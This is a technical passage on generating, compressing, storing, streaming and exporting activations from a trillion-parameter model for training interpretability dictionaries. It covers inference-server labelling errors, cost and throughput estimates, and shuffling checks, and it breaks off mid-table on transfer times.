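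When Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16, about 50% of the fp32 dictionary's latents survived, slightly fewer than with 8-bit storage of fp32 activations. But large models normally run in bf16 or lower precision, so there are no fp32 activations to preserve, and the bf16 activations are the appropriate baseline for compressed files.

A smaller format could instead store activations from more text in the same space. Yeung trained one SAE on 20 million activations in fp16 and another on 79 million in standardized 4-bit, with the same file size and 98 million presentations for each. The two SAEs matched reference SAEs from other seeds equally well, at 32.6%. This agrees with the earlier finding that replaying a limited recording does little harm, though the comparison does not measure the effect on concepts too rare to appear in the smaller recording.

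Smaller files did not make training much faster either. On an A100, the best speed with 4-bit files was 1.09 times the best with fp32, and that required unpacking them on the GPU. When the CPU did the unpacking, 4-bit files were slower.

### CLT-Forge's compression

Draye and colleagues built compression into CLT-Forge because a CLT needs activations from every layer. The library rounds activations to int8 with one scale per layer for each chunk of the file, then applies zstd. It also offers int4 and int2, which produce larger errors.

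According to the paper, storing activations in int8 instead of 16-bit format reduces their size 4- to 7-fold, with a 2–3% drop in reconstruction quality. Draye and colleagues give the reduction as 4- to 8-fold in the code's README.

In the paper's worked example, the activations for 300 million tokens from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters shrink from about 20 TB to 4 TB, a factor of 5. The starting size is puzzling, however. The model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so the MLP inputs and outputs should take up

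$$3 \times 10^8 \times 32 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \approx 39\ \text{TB}$$

at 16 bits. Half of that is 20 TB, so the example may count only one vector per layer. If the full 39 TB shrank by a factor of 5, the result would be about 8 TB instead of 4.

Rounding from 16 to 8 bits gives a factor of 2, so any further reduction has to come from zstd. zstd can shrink the files further if most of the codes are close to zero, which happens when a few outliers set the scale for a whole layer. High compression can therefore be a sign of lost information. In Yeung's experiments, zstd shrank naive 4-bit files by a factor of 2.65 and standardized ones by only 1.28, because the naive files had less information left in them. Draye and colleagues do not compare the resulting latents with those from a new seed, so it is unclear how much their CLTs lose. When planning an 8-bit export, it is safer to assume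 a factor of 2 than 4 or more.

### A pilot for a trillion-parameter model

For 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the sizes would be:

| Storage | Size |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 43 TB |
| Goodfire's compressed files | 33 TB |
| 8-bit | 22 TB |
| 4-bit, standardized | 11 TB |
| 4-bit, standardized, with zstd at GPT-2's ratio | 8 TB |

Rounding activations to 4 bits would take about a third of the space Goodfire used, before any further compression. Inputs and outputs for every MLP block would shrink from 5.2 PB to 1.3 PB, which is still too much for most outside researchers.

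No one has published a test of 4-bit storage for dictionary training at this scale, so it would be sensible to run a pilot before rounding a full recording. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, 20 million activations would probably be enough, and they take up only 287 GB at 16 bits. Yeung's procedure, adapted to this case, starts with a reference SAE trained on the 16-bit files and adds four runs:

- one with the same seed and the same files, to find the ceiling (it may be below 100% if the training software isn't exactly repeatable);
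- two with new seeds, to find the floor;
- one with tiny changes to a millionth of the values, to show how sensitive training is.

Each storage format then needs one more run with the reference seed. Testing standardized 4-bit, 8-bit and fp8 would bring the total to eight runs. If 4-bit survival is only slightly above the floor, repeating the comparison with other seeds would show whether the difference is real. The pilot should use the kind of dictionary planned for the full project, and a transcoder pilot has to compress both the MLP inputs and outputs.

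Survival counts leave out latents active on fewer than one token in a thousand, which may include the ones safety researchers care about most. An easy extra check is to collect examples of a rare concept, train one linear probe on their 16-bit activations and another on the 4-bit versions, and compare accuracy. In Yeung's two probing tasks, standardized and rotated 4-bit rounding changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, while naive rounding lowered it by about 6 points.

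The provider should keep the pilot's 16-bit files until the researcher chooses a format. If 4 bits is too few, 8-bit files would take up 22 TB, which is still a third smaller than Goodfire's.

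## Generating activations from a very large model

Running a trillion-parameter model over text to generate activations takes an inference server, the software companies use to answer many requests at once. Inference servers are fast partly because they merge, split and skip text, which makes it easy to attach an activation to the wrong token. Goodfire recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking by modifying SGLang, one of the two leading open-source servers, along with vLLM.

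### Prefill without decoding

A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Decode is much slower per token, since the GPUs spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

Recording activations needs only prefill. Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a model reading its own finished transcript computes the same activations as when it wrote the text, apart from rounding. Goodfire therefore prepared the text in advance and recorded activations as the model read it. If a researcher wants the model's own reasoning and nobody has saved any, the provider has to generate it first, and Goodfire's speed doesn't include that step.

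### From the GPUs to the disk

Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire spread each running copy over eight. The recording then takes six steps:

1. The eight GPUs read a batch of text, each computing part of every layer.
2. After the chosen layer's MLP block, the GPUs merge their partial results, and each GPU then holds the complete residual stream. Goodfire captures it here, so it never has to assemble a vector from pieces.
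3. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, an area of its own memory set aside beforehand. The copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
4. The server adds a small record to a queue. It contains the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
5. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to pinned memory, a part of the CPU's memory that the operating system cannot relocate. The GPU can transfer data there in the background.
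6. Another thread splits the batch into its original sequences, labels them, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The staging buffer and the separate threads keep the model from waiting for slower hardware. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the model had to wait for each transfer, prefill took more than twice as long. With the paper's own tool, DMI-Lib, which stages activations much as Goodfire does, prefill took 1.4% longer.

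### The labels each vector needs

Every saved vector needs a token ID, a document ID and a position within the document. At 4, 8 and 4 bytes respectively, these labels add 16 bytes to each 14,336-byte vector, or 48 GB over 3 billion tokens. They take less space if each file holds whole documents in order. The layer, the exact recording point and the model version need saving only once per file.

Without these labels, researchers cannot look up the passages that activate a latent, so they cannot interpret the dictionary. The token ID alone is not enough, because the same word can activate different latents in different contexts.

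Wrong token labels can be worse than missing ones. If every label is off by one position, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge appears to respond to the word after the name. Training an SAE won't reveal the mistake, because the labels don't affect explained variance. Training a transcoder can catch slightly more errors, since pairing one token's MLP input with another token's output would ruin the reconstruction, but it won't reveal the mistake if both vectors carry the same wrong label.

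### How inference servers mix up activations

**Mixed batches.** A server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one list. Prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens become 12 rows, and the recording software has to cut the list after rows 5 and 8. The user fuvty reported a case in *Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing* where SGLang cut it in the wrong places. Four requests should have received one activation each, but received something like 1, 3, 0 and 0. The total was still four, so counting rows over the whole batch would not have caught the error.

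**Cached text.** Servers save intermediate results for text they have recently processed and skip that text when it comes up again. Dutch-voyage (2025), in *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, traced fuvty's problem to this caching. SGLang was splitting the batch by each prompt's full length, although the batch contained only uncached tokens.

Suppose prompt A has 10 tokens, 6 of them cached, and prompt B has 8 tokens, none cached. The batch has 12 rows, one for each uncached token. Splitting the rows by full prompt length gives A ten rows, the last six of which belong to B, and leaves B with two. Splitting them by the number of uncached tokens correctly gives A four rows and B eight, but A's six cached tokens still have no activations. Another user found that with Dutch-voyage's proposed fix, sending the same prompt again still returned an activation for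 only one token.

The simplest solution is to turn the cache off while recording. Leaving it on avoids saving shared text repeatedly, but each document's labels then have to point to the earlier recording of that text.

**Chunked prompts.** A server may split a long prompt into pieces and process them in separate passes. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, a 20,000-token transcript takes three passes, and row numbering restarts at zero in each. If the recording software doesn't correct for this, positions 0 to 3,615 appear three times and no position after 8,191 appears. Checking that each position in each document occurs exactly once catches this error, as well as missing cached text and duplicate recordings, but not swapped labels on two documents of equal length.

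**Weights split across GPUs.** When eight GPUs share an MLP block, each computes a partial output $y_g$, and the true output is their sum:

$$y = \sum_{g=1}^{8} y_g$$

Each partial output typically has the full 7,168 values, so a file of partial outputs looks normal. After the merge, all eight GPUs hold the same vector, so recording on every GPU would save it eight times. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, records on only one GPU for this reason. The provider can check the recording point by comparing the vectors for one token on two GPUs, which should differ before the merge and match after it.

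Matching vectors can still come from the wrong site. SGLang and vLLM often keep a layer's MLP output separate from the rest of the residual stream until the next layer begins, so software that saves only the first of the two records the MLP output instead of the full residual stream.

**Prerecorded GPU operations.** To save time, a server can record the GPU operations for a batch as a CUDA graph and replay them. Ordinary Python code for capturing activations runs when the server records the graph but not when it replays it, so activations can go missing. Each replay also reuses the same memory, so activations that aren't copied promptly get overwritten.

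Goodfire did not use CUDA graphs because they mainly help with decode. SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* explains that SGLang has since enabled them for prefill by default. The server pads each batch with zeros to reach a size it has already recorded. A batch of 1,300 tokens becomes 1,536 rows, and the last 236 correspond to no token. For models with Kimi K2's type of attention, batches of more than 2,048 tokens skip the graphs by default, so an error may affect only small batches. One setting turns off CUDA graphs for prefill.

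The most general test is to generate reference vectors by processing a few hundred documents one at a time, with caching, chunking and graphs turned off, and compare them with the main recording. Each saved vector should be almost identical to the reference vector for the same document and position, and much closer to it than to the reference vectors for neighbouring positions. It won't match exactly, because rounding depends on what else is in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can change the choice of expert, so a few tokens may differ noticeably. The sample should include long documents, repeated prompts and both small and large batches.

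Recording the vector that enters the first layer for the same sample also adds little overhead. In Kimi K2 Thinking, this vector depends only on the token, so you can look it up in the model's table of token vectors to find which token the row actually came from.

Some of the reference runs should use different software. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes testing Neuronpedia's recording software against other tools on more than 50 models. The comparison exposed several incorrect outputs from those tools.

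### Speed and computation

Goodfire recorded 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node. For 3 billion tokens on ten nodes:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400\ \text{seconds} \approx 6\ \text{hours}$$

This comes to about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire says that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same machines.

The amount of computation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

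$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^9) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}$$

This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention blocks, which add more for long documents. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would make the estimate 31 times too high.

An H100 or H200 GPU can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the computation would take 54 GPU-hours. If Goodfire used such GPUs, it achieved about 11% of the maximum speed, so a better-tuned pipeline could probably run considerably faster.

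### Evidence from draft-model training

Much of the recent software for exporting activations comes from work on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Many recent draft models take the large model's activations as input, so training one requires recording activations from several layers, often for more than a billion tokens.

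The best comparison with Goodfire's run is PyTorch's *TorchSpec*, which trained a draft model for Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model with a width of 7,168. The run used 6 billion tokens and 1,500 H200 GPU-hours, including the time spent training the draft model. It exported four vectors per token. PyTorch recommends eight GPUs for running Kimi and eight for training. If the run used that split, Kimi processed about 17,800 tokens per second on its eight GPUs and exported about 1 GB per second. Goodfire's speed therefore doesn't seem unusual, and exporting from four sites is feasible.

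Smaller models are much faster. Kim, Kil and colleagues (2026), in *SpecZip*, recorded five layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B and compressed the activations on the GPU before exporting them. This took 28.9 microseconds of GPU time per token, compared with 28.2 for running the model alone. Recording through vLLM took about 2.7 times as long. The table gives the speeds for eight GPUs.

| Recording | Model | Vectors per token | Tokens per second | Data before compression |
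|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 | 14,000 | 0.2 GB/s |
| PyTorch | Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 17,800 (inferred) | 1.0 GB/s |
| Kim and colleagues, vLLM | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 100,000 | 2.6 GB/s |
| Kim and colleagues, own training software | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 277,000 | 7.1 GB/s |

A provider no longer has to modify a server as Goodfire did, because vLLM has included a feature for exporting activations since version 0.18. As Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the feature adds a fake draft model that saves the activations it receives instead of proposing tokens. vLLM stores these activations in the same kind of memory as its cached text, and a separate component writes them to files.

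Each file holds the activations and token IDs for one request, in order. It doesn't include a document ID, so the provider has to record which document each request contained. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the feature saves only prompt tokens by default and doesn't work with chunked prompts. *Speculators v0.5.0* (Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same feature to train draft models, either from saved files or while vLLM is running.

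For SGLang, LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) provides a small patch that records activations during prefill without generating text. It includes a training recipe for Kimi K3. LMSYS found that the choice of text mattered more than any other setting, and that draft models did best on responses written by the large model. That result concerns predicting the large model's next words, so it doesn't show that a dictionary would benefit equally.

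These tools mostly record the residual stream, which is not enough for transcoders. Subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next gives the attention and MLP outputs combined, not the MLP output alone. DMI-Lib can record MLP inputs and outputs directly, as ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* shows for Qwen3-4B. Yu and colleagues found that recording at these points left a small Qwen model's output exactly the same. But the largest model in their speed tests had 14 billion parameters, so a provider should test DMI-Lib on a small sample before using it on a trillion-parameter model.

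### The first bottleneck

At 14,000 tokens per second, one site on Kimi K2 Thinking produces about 0.2 GB of activations per second on each node. The MLP inputs and outputs at all 61 layers produce 122 times as much, or 24.5 GB per second. The smallest eight-GPU cloud node that Kim and colleagues considered has 6.4 TB of local disk space. The table compares that capacity with the uncompressed output of one of Goodfire's ten nodes.

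| What the node records | Data rate | Total over six hours | Time to fill 6.4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.2 GB/s | 4.3 TB | 8.9 hours |
| One transcoder's input and output | 0.4 GB/s | 8.6 TB | 4.4 hours |
| Residual stream at four layers | 0.8 GB/s | 17 TB | 2.2 hours |
| All MLP inputs and outputs | 24.5 GB/s | 525 TB | 4.4 minutes |

Disk space therefore runs out first as the number of sites grows. Larger disks or shared storage fix this, but they also have to accept data fast enough. If a node can write 5 GB per second, recording every MLP input and output slows it to about 2,900 tokens per second, and the six-hour job takes 29 hours.

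A slow disk can make the model seem slow. When the writing thread falls behind, the CPU's memory fills up, then the GPU's staging buffer, and then the model has to wait. At 24.5 GB per second, a terabyte of memory fills in about 40 seconds. DMI-Lib can instead skip some requests, which suits a service with users waiting for answers. When recording activations, it is better to let the model wait, because skipping requests when the system is busy could leave out some kinds of text more than others.

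With fast enough storage, the next limit is probably the PCIe connection between the GPU and the CPU. The current PCIe generation, used in H100 servers, carries at most about 64 GB per second per GPU, and the previous one about 32. Sending everything through one GPU would take up much of that capacity. But all eight GPUs hold the merged vectors, so the provider can have each GPU export an eighth of the layers, at about 3 GB per second.

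In a prefill-only test by Yu and colleagues, recording at a few points slowed the model by 13 to 32%, while recording at all 325 points overloaded this connection and made the model take about seven to eight times as long. The 325-point recording included attention patterns, which can be far larger than activations, so a transcoder recording would slow the model less. In their tests with both prefill and decode, recording at 224 to 280 points slowed the model by less than 7%, because decode produces activations slowly. A tool's overhead can therefore be much lower in ordinary use than in a bulk recording.

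Compressing activations on the GPU reduces the load on both the connection and the disk. Kim and colleagues' method shrinks activations 16-fold, but it is based on PCA, so it could lose rare concepts. Standardized 4-bit rounding would be safer. The provider could measure each channel's mean and standard deviation on a small sample, then use them to standardize and round the activations before they leave the GPU. All the MLP inputs and outputs would then total about 6 GB per second, though each of the ten nodes would still produce about 130 TB.

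## Storing activations or streaming them into training

Streaming avoids most of this storage, but it requires a fast connection between the model and the training machines. A provider has one in its own data centre, as does an outside lab that runs an open model. With such a connection, the choice is mostly a trade-off between disk space and GPU time. Google DeepMind stored the activations for the first Gemma Scope, and Llama Scope streamed them.

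### Gemma Scope's stored pipeline

Lieberum and colleagues generated activations from Gemma 2, shuffled them in buckets of about a million, and saved them as raw 32-bit numbers in files of 10 to 20 GiB, called shards. A shard holds 0.75 to 1.5 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, so 8 billion activations from one site fill 5,000 to 11,000 shards.

Reading the shards fast enough is a problem of its own. An SAE is a shallow network that finishes each training step quickly, and every token brings thousands of numbers instead of a single token ID. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for the disk took more than 1 GiB per second. The timings that Lieberum and colleagues report explain this figure. An SAE with 131,072 latents got through a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU v3 chips, Google's own AI processors. At 14,336 bytes per activation:

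$$\frac{4{,}096}{0.045\ \text{s}} \times 14{,}336\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.3 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 1.2\ \text{GiB per second}$$

Smaller SAEs need faster disks because each batch takes less time to process. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs an eighth as much computation, so the same chips could use nearly 10 GiB of activations per second.

If several jobs training on the same site each read the files directly, they would multiply the load on the disks. Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the jobs, so one disk read can supply many SAEs. Each server reads its own slice of the site's data, keeps some batches in memory and sends them to any job that requests them, replacing the oldest batches with new ones. The *decode clt* library for training CLTs also includes a server that stores activations and sends them to the training machines.

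Jobs run at different speeds, because some crash and larger SAEs take longer. Each job therefore tracks the batches it has processed, and the servers can go through the dataset again to supply the ones a slow job missed. Jobs may train on different data, or on the same data in a different order, but Lieberum and colleagues found the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback.

### The price of keeping the files

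They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expect this to hold in general, though the exact numbers depend on the model and hardware. The stored files also let them try new sparsity settings and retrain SAEs whenever they wanted. They would favour generating activations on the fly if disk space were limited, the disks were too slow, or they knew every combination of training settings in advance.

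For a single site, the argument for storing activations is stronger for Kimi K2 Thinking than for Gemma 2 9B. A 16-bit Kimi activation and a 32-bit Gemma activation both take up 14,336 bytes. But Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token and Gemma about 9 billion, so regenerating each byte takes about 3.5 times as much computation for Kimi.

At cloud prices, the advantage may still be much smaller than tenfold. Suppose storage costs \$20 per TB per month and a GPU costs \$2.50 per hour (both illustrative). Storing 3 billion activations from one Kimi layer, or 43 TB, then costs \$860 a month. Regenerating them at Goodfire's speed takes 480 GPU-hours, or \$1,200. Ten days of storage costs about a quarter as much as regenerating the activations once, and after six weeks storage costs more. Google's own disks probably cost much less per month than rented ones, which may explain part of the difference.

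A CLT needs the input and output of all 61 MLP blocks, which take 122 times as much storage as a single site but almost the same computation to generate. At the same prices, keeping the files saves money over regenerating them only if training goes through them at least once every eight hours or so, compared with once every six weeks for a single site.

### Llama Scope's streaming buffer

He and colleagues saved no activations in advance. They kept a buffer in memory and repeated four steps:

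1. Llama-3.1-8B runs on new text until the buffer is full.
2. The software shuffles the buffer.
3. The SAE trains on activations drawn from it at random.
4. When training has used half of the buffer, it pauses and the language model fills the space again.

Each refill leaves the unused half of the buffer in place, so old and new documents mix. An activation has a 50% chance of still being in the buffer at the next refill, and about one in eight remains after three refills.

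Every GPU held a full copy of the language model and its own buffer, while the SAE was split across the GPUs. At each training step, the GPUs pooled small batches from their buffers, so every part of the SAE trained on the same combined batch. This works well because generating activations is slow but takes little memory, whereas an SAE trains quickly but needs a lot of memory for its weights and gradients. Kimi K2 Thinking is too large to copy onto each GPU, so a provider would more likely run the model and SAE training on separate GPUs at the same time.

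Llama Scope estimates that storing activations instead of streaming them requires about 2 TB of disk and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. Two terabytes holds about 240 million of its activations. Most university groups could now afford that for one site in the model, but Llama Scope covers 128.

Streaming increases the compute needed for later experiments, because trying another sparsity level or dictionary size means running the language model again. This repeated generation is a key limitation of their method, according to He and colleagues, who trained SAEs of two sizes at each position. Finding the passages that activate each latent also means running the model again, but over much less text. Draye and colleagues suggest using 10 million tokens for this step, which would take one of Goodfire's eight-GPU nodes about 12 minutes.

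Streaming also makes exact reruns nearly impossible, because running the same text again gives slightly different activations, and Yeung found that tiny changes early in training alter many latents. Stored files at least let a researcher start each run from identical bytes.

Finally, training cannot reuse an activation once it has left the buffer, so every training example must be a newly computed activation, which takes a lot of compute for a model the size of Kimi.

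### When a cache saves time

CLT-Forge can compute activations during training or read them from a cache on disk. Draye and colleagues compared the two and found that reading from the cache supplied activations faster. Creating the cache takes extra time because the software has to convert and write the data, but many workers can share the job, each processing different text. Draye and colleagues recommend computing activations during training when disk space is short or for quick experiments with designs and settings. Otherwise, they consider caching more efficient.

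The time saved depends on how often training uses each activation. Draye and colleagues plot it for several levels of parallel cache creation and mark the break-even points on the plot, without giving numbers in the text. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for the intermediate results that inference servers save for text they have already processed, gives a general formula for such a break-even. Adapted to activations, the number of uses at which a cache starts to save time is

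$$r^* = \frac{t_{\text{build}}}{t_{\text{compute}} - t_{\text{read}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{build}}$ is the time to compute and save an activation, $t_{\text{compute}}$ is the time to compute it without saving, and $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time to load it. One of Goodfire's nodes takes 71 microseconds per activation. If the disk moves 1 GB per second, writing and reading take about 14 microseconds each, and

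$$r^* \approx \frac{71 + 14}{71 - 14} \approx 1.5$$

A cache for one Kimi layer is therefore faster from the second use.

However often training reuses cached activations, a cache saves time only if the disk can deliver them faster than the model can produce them. This is easy for one site on a Kimi node but hard for every MLP input and output. It can be harder for smaller models than for large ones. In the fastest recording by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-4B produced activations faster than many disks can read them. Even when a cache doesn't save time, it would free the model's GPUs for other work.

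*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), also about inference servers, adds storage and transfer prices to this kind of calculation. Storage costs less per use as the number of uses grows, but the transfer charge applies to every load. A researcher who plans many passes should therefore copy the files to the training site once instead of reading them from a distant store each time.

Stronger compression is also more useful when activations are written once and read often. CLT-Forge offers LZ4, which writes quickly, and zstd, which writes more slowly but makes smaller files. In this comparison, 8-bit rounding with compression shrank the files by at most a factor of 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues report better figures for both elsewhere, which is another reason to plan cautiously.

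### How much computation replay saves

Koriagin and colleagues compare the computation for two ways of training the same dictionary. One generates a new activation for each of $N$ presentations. The other generates $U$ activations once and replays them until it reaches $N$. With $C_{\text{gen}}$ for the cost of generating an activation and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ for the cost of training on it, streaming takes this many times as much computation as replay:

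$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

When generation dominates the cost, the ratio approaches $N/U$, the number of passes. When training dominates, it approaches 1 and replay saves almost nothing.

On Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire's speed works out at 571 microseconds of GPU time per activation. The training cost can be estimated from the size of the SAE. It has about $2Md$ weights, and each weight takes about six operations per presentation (two to compute the reconstruction and four to update the weight), so

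$$C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 12\,M\,d\ \text{operations}$$

The chips that Lieberum and colleagues used reached about half of their maximum speed on such work. If a GPU that can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second also reaches about half of its maximum, one presentation takes about 2.8 microseconds with 16,000 latents and 22 microseconds with 128,000.

Koriagin and colleagues' smallest dictionary reached its plateau with 20 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations. With those numbers, in millions, the ratio for Kimi is

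$$\frac{1{,}280 \times (571 + 2.8)}{20 \times 571 + 1{,}280 \times 2.8} \approx 49$$

The largest dictionary needed 160 million unique activations for the same number of presentations:

$$\frac{1{,}280 \times (571 + 22)}{160 \times 571 + 1{,}280 \times 22} \approx 6.4$$

The table adds a dictionary with a million latents, assuming 1,250 unique activations per latent and eight passes. Its last column shows the ratio if the inference server also reached half of the GPUs' maximum speed, instead of the roughly 11% that Goodfire seems to have achieved.

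| Latents | Unique activations | Presentations | GPU-hours, streaming | GPU-hours, replay | Ratio | Ratio with a faster server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 1.28 billion | 204 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.28 billion | 211 | 33 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 1.25 billion | 10 billion | 2,065 | 676 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The ratio falls as dictionaries grow, because training takes up more of the total and each activation gets fewer repeats. But the number of GPU-hours saved is largest for the million-latent dictionary, at about 1,400.

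These are estimates of computation, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure total running time. The formula leaves out disk access and two possible savings. A server can stop after the recorded layer, which roughly halves the computation needed to generate activations for a middle layer, and training software can skip inactive latents. Streaming takes more computation but covers rare features better. Koriagin and colleagues also see a use for it when storage is limited or the activations change over time, for example because the text changes.

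The saving comes from reusing activations, which doesn't require storing them on disk. A streaming buffer could use each activation eight times before discarding it. The model would then generate the same 160 million activations for the 128,000-latent dictionary, and the trainer would never store more than the buffer holds. It is unclear whether repeats work as well when they come close together. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, training went through a whole recording before reusing an activation, and they leave gradual refreshing of the buffer to future work.

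### Training several dictionaries from one stream

One run of the language model can supply activations to several dictionaries at once. The trainer sends each batch to all of them, then discards it. This suits projects where the researchers know which dictionary sizes and sparsity levels they want, one of the conditions under which Lieberum and colleagues would generate activations on the fly.

For eight dictionaries with 128,000 latents each, trained on Kimi activations for 1.28 billion presentations, the estimates above give:

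| Arrangement | Tokens through Kimi | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate streams | 10.2 billion | 1,690 |
| One shared stream | 1.28 billion | 266 |
| Stored activations, replayed | 160 million | 88 |

Sharing the stream removes most of the waste without storing any files. It also reduces the time the training GPUs spend waiting for activations from Kimi, which would otherwise be much of their time. The next table shows how many activations per second one GPU could train on, and what share of the time it would be busy if a single Kimi node supplied 14,000 per second.

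| Latents | Activations per second, one GPU | Data rate | GPU time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 363,000 | 5.2 GB/s | 4% |
| 128,000 | 45,000 | 0.65 GB/s | 31% |
| 1 million | 5,800 | 0.08 GB/s | 100% (needs 2.4 GPUs) |

One GPU could therefore train three dictionaries of 128,000 latents and keep up with the stream, if they fit in its memory. Each needs about 29 GB in 32-bit numbers for its weights, gradients and optimizer state (the running averages used to set the size of each update), so an 80 GB GPU has room for only two. The million-latent dictionary would slow the stream unless the trainer spread it over several GPUs.

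A shared stream can run only as fast as its slowest dictionary trains. If one job crashes, either the others wait for it or it misses data. Unlike Gemma Scope's servers, the streaming server cannot resend that data. Frequent checkpoints and a large buffer reduce the damage.

The trainer can also save a random sample of the stream. Keeping one activation in eight from 1.28 billion leaves 160 million, or 2.3 TB at 16 bits, spread evenly over the text. Replaying that sample is enough to train a later dictionary of up to about 128,000 latents, if the plateau that Koriagin and colleagues found for Llama also holds for Kimi. Saving it would be an easy precaution in case every dictionary turns out to have the wrong sparsity after the stream has ended.

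### Checking the shuffle

Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another. A batch drawn from a few documents therefore carries less information than its size suggests, and the dictionary's weights swing towards whatever those documents are about. If a batch of $B$ activations has $m$ from each document, and activations in the same document have an average correlation of $\rho$, the batch is roughly as informative as

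$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (m - 1)\,\rho}$$

independent activations. The table uses $B = 4{,}096$ and an illustrative correlation of 0.1.

| Text | Bucket size | Activations per document in a batch | $B_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of 1,024 tokens | No shuffling | 1,024 | 40 |
| Passages of 1,024 tokens | 1 million | 4 | 3,100 |
| Transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 1 million | 82 | 450 |
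| Transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 10 million | 8 | 2,400 |

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that a perfect shuffle would not have improved their SAEs much, though they did not check this systematically. The second row is consistent with their guess. But for long agent transcripts, a bucket of a million activations covers only 50 documents, so a larger bucket seems worthwhile. Ten million activations from one Kimi layer take up 143 GB, which fits in a server's memory. Every MLP input and output for a million tokens takes up 1.75 TB, so a trainer streaming activations to a CLT would have to spread the buffer over several machines or take shorter pieces from more documents.

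A bucket of this size doesn't help if the text is sorted, with all the code before the web pages. Shuffling the documents before running the model fixes this, and is easy because text takes up little space.

The quickest test of a shuffle is to count how many different documents appear in a few batches. Another is to average the activations in each batch. If these averages vary much more than those of equally large batches drawn at random from the whole dataset, the shuffle is poor. In a streaming run, a training loss that jumps at every refill is also a warning, because it means the new text differs from what was already in the buffer.

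### Finding idle accelerators

A training job that is short of data can look normal apart from being slow. To test for this, load one batch into GPU memory and train on it repeatedly for a minute. If the steps become much faster, the job had been waiting for data. (The dictionary from this test is useless, so run it on a copy.)

The delay may come from the language model, the disk, or the final transfer from CPU memory to the accelerator. Timing each one separately shows which to fix. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs the final transfer took longer than the training step, so they gave each chip a different share of the batch. For larger SAEs, they divided the latents among the chips instead, which avoids exchanging the full gradients at every step. They recommend splitting the batch only enough that the transfer finishes slightly before the training step.

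### Finding errors in the data order

When GPUs split the dictionary's latents between them, they all need the same batch, because they add their partial reconstructions together. If their batches differ, the sum mixes unrelated tokens and explained variance collapses. When each GPU instead holds a full copy of the dictionary, each needs a different batch. If they all receive the same one by mistake, training looks normal, but each step on eight GPUs is no more useful than a step on one. Comparing a checksum of the batch across GPUs catches both errors.

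Transcoders add another risk, because their inputs and outputs may be in separate files. Shuffling the two files differently pairs inputs with other tokens' outputs. Shuffling one list of token positions and using it for both files is safer.

Batch order also matters when comparing finished dictionaries. If two SAEs differ in sparsity but also received their batches in different orders, as could happen with Gemma Scope's servers, some of their latents would probably have differed even at equal sparsity, given how sensitive Yeung found training to be. For a close comparison, both jobs should start from the same seed and receive identical batches in the same order, even if the faster one has to wait. Logging the document IDs and positions in every batch lets the researcher confirm this afterwards. At 12 bytes per activation, the log for 1.28 billion presentations takes only about 15 GB.

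## Sending activations to an outside researcher

Activations sent to an outside researcher travel over a slower connection than the data centre's own network, and the provider has to agree to release them. The slower connection is a minor problem for activations from one site in Kimi K2 Thinking, which can arrive within hours and cost a few thousand dollars to send. The provider's agreement is harder to get because the files are many times larger than the model's weights, and at least one provider has begun limiting outbound traffic to make weights hard to steal.

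### Transfer times

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line:

$$t = \frac{8 \times \text{bytes}}{\text{line rate in bits per second}}$$

Sending Goodfire's 33 TB of activations over a 10 Gbit/s line takes about 7.3 hours, slightly longer than the six hours that ten nodes take to record them.

| Export from Kimi K2 Thinking | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
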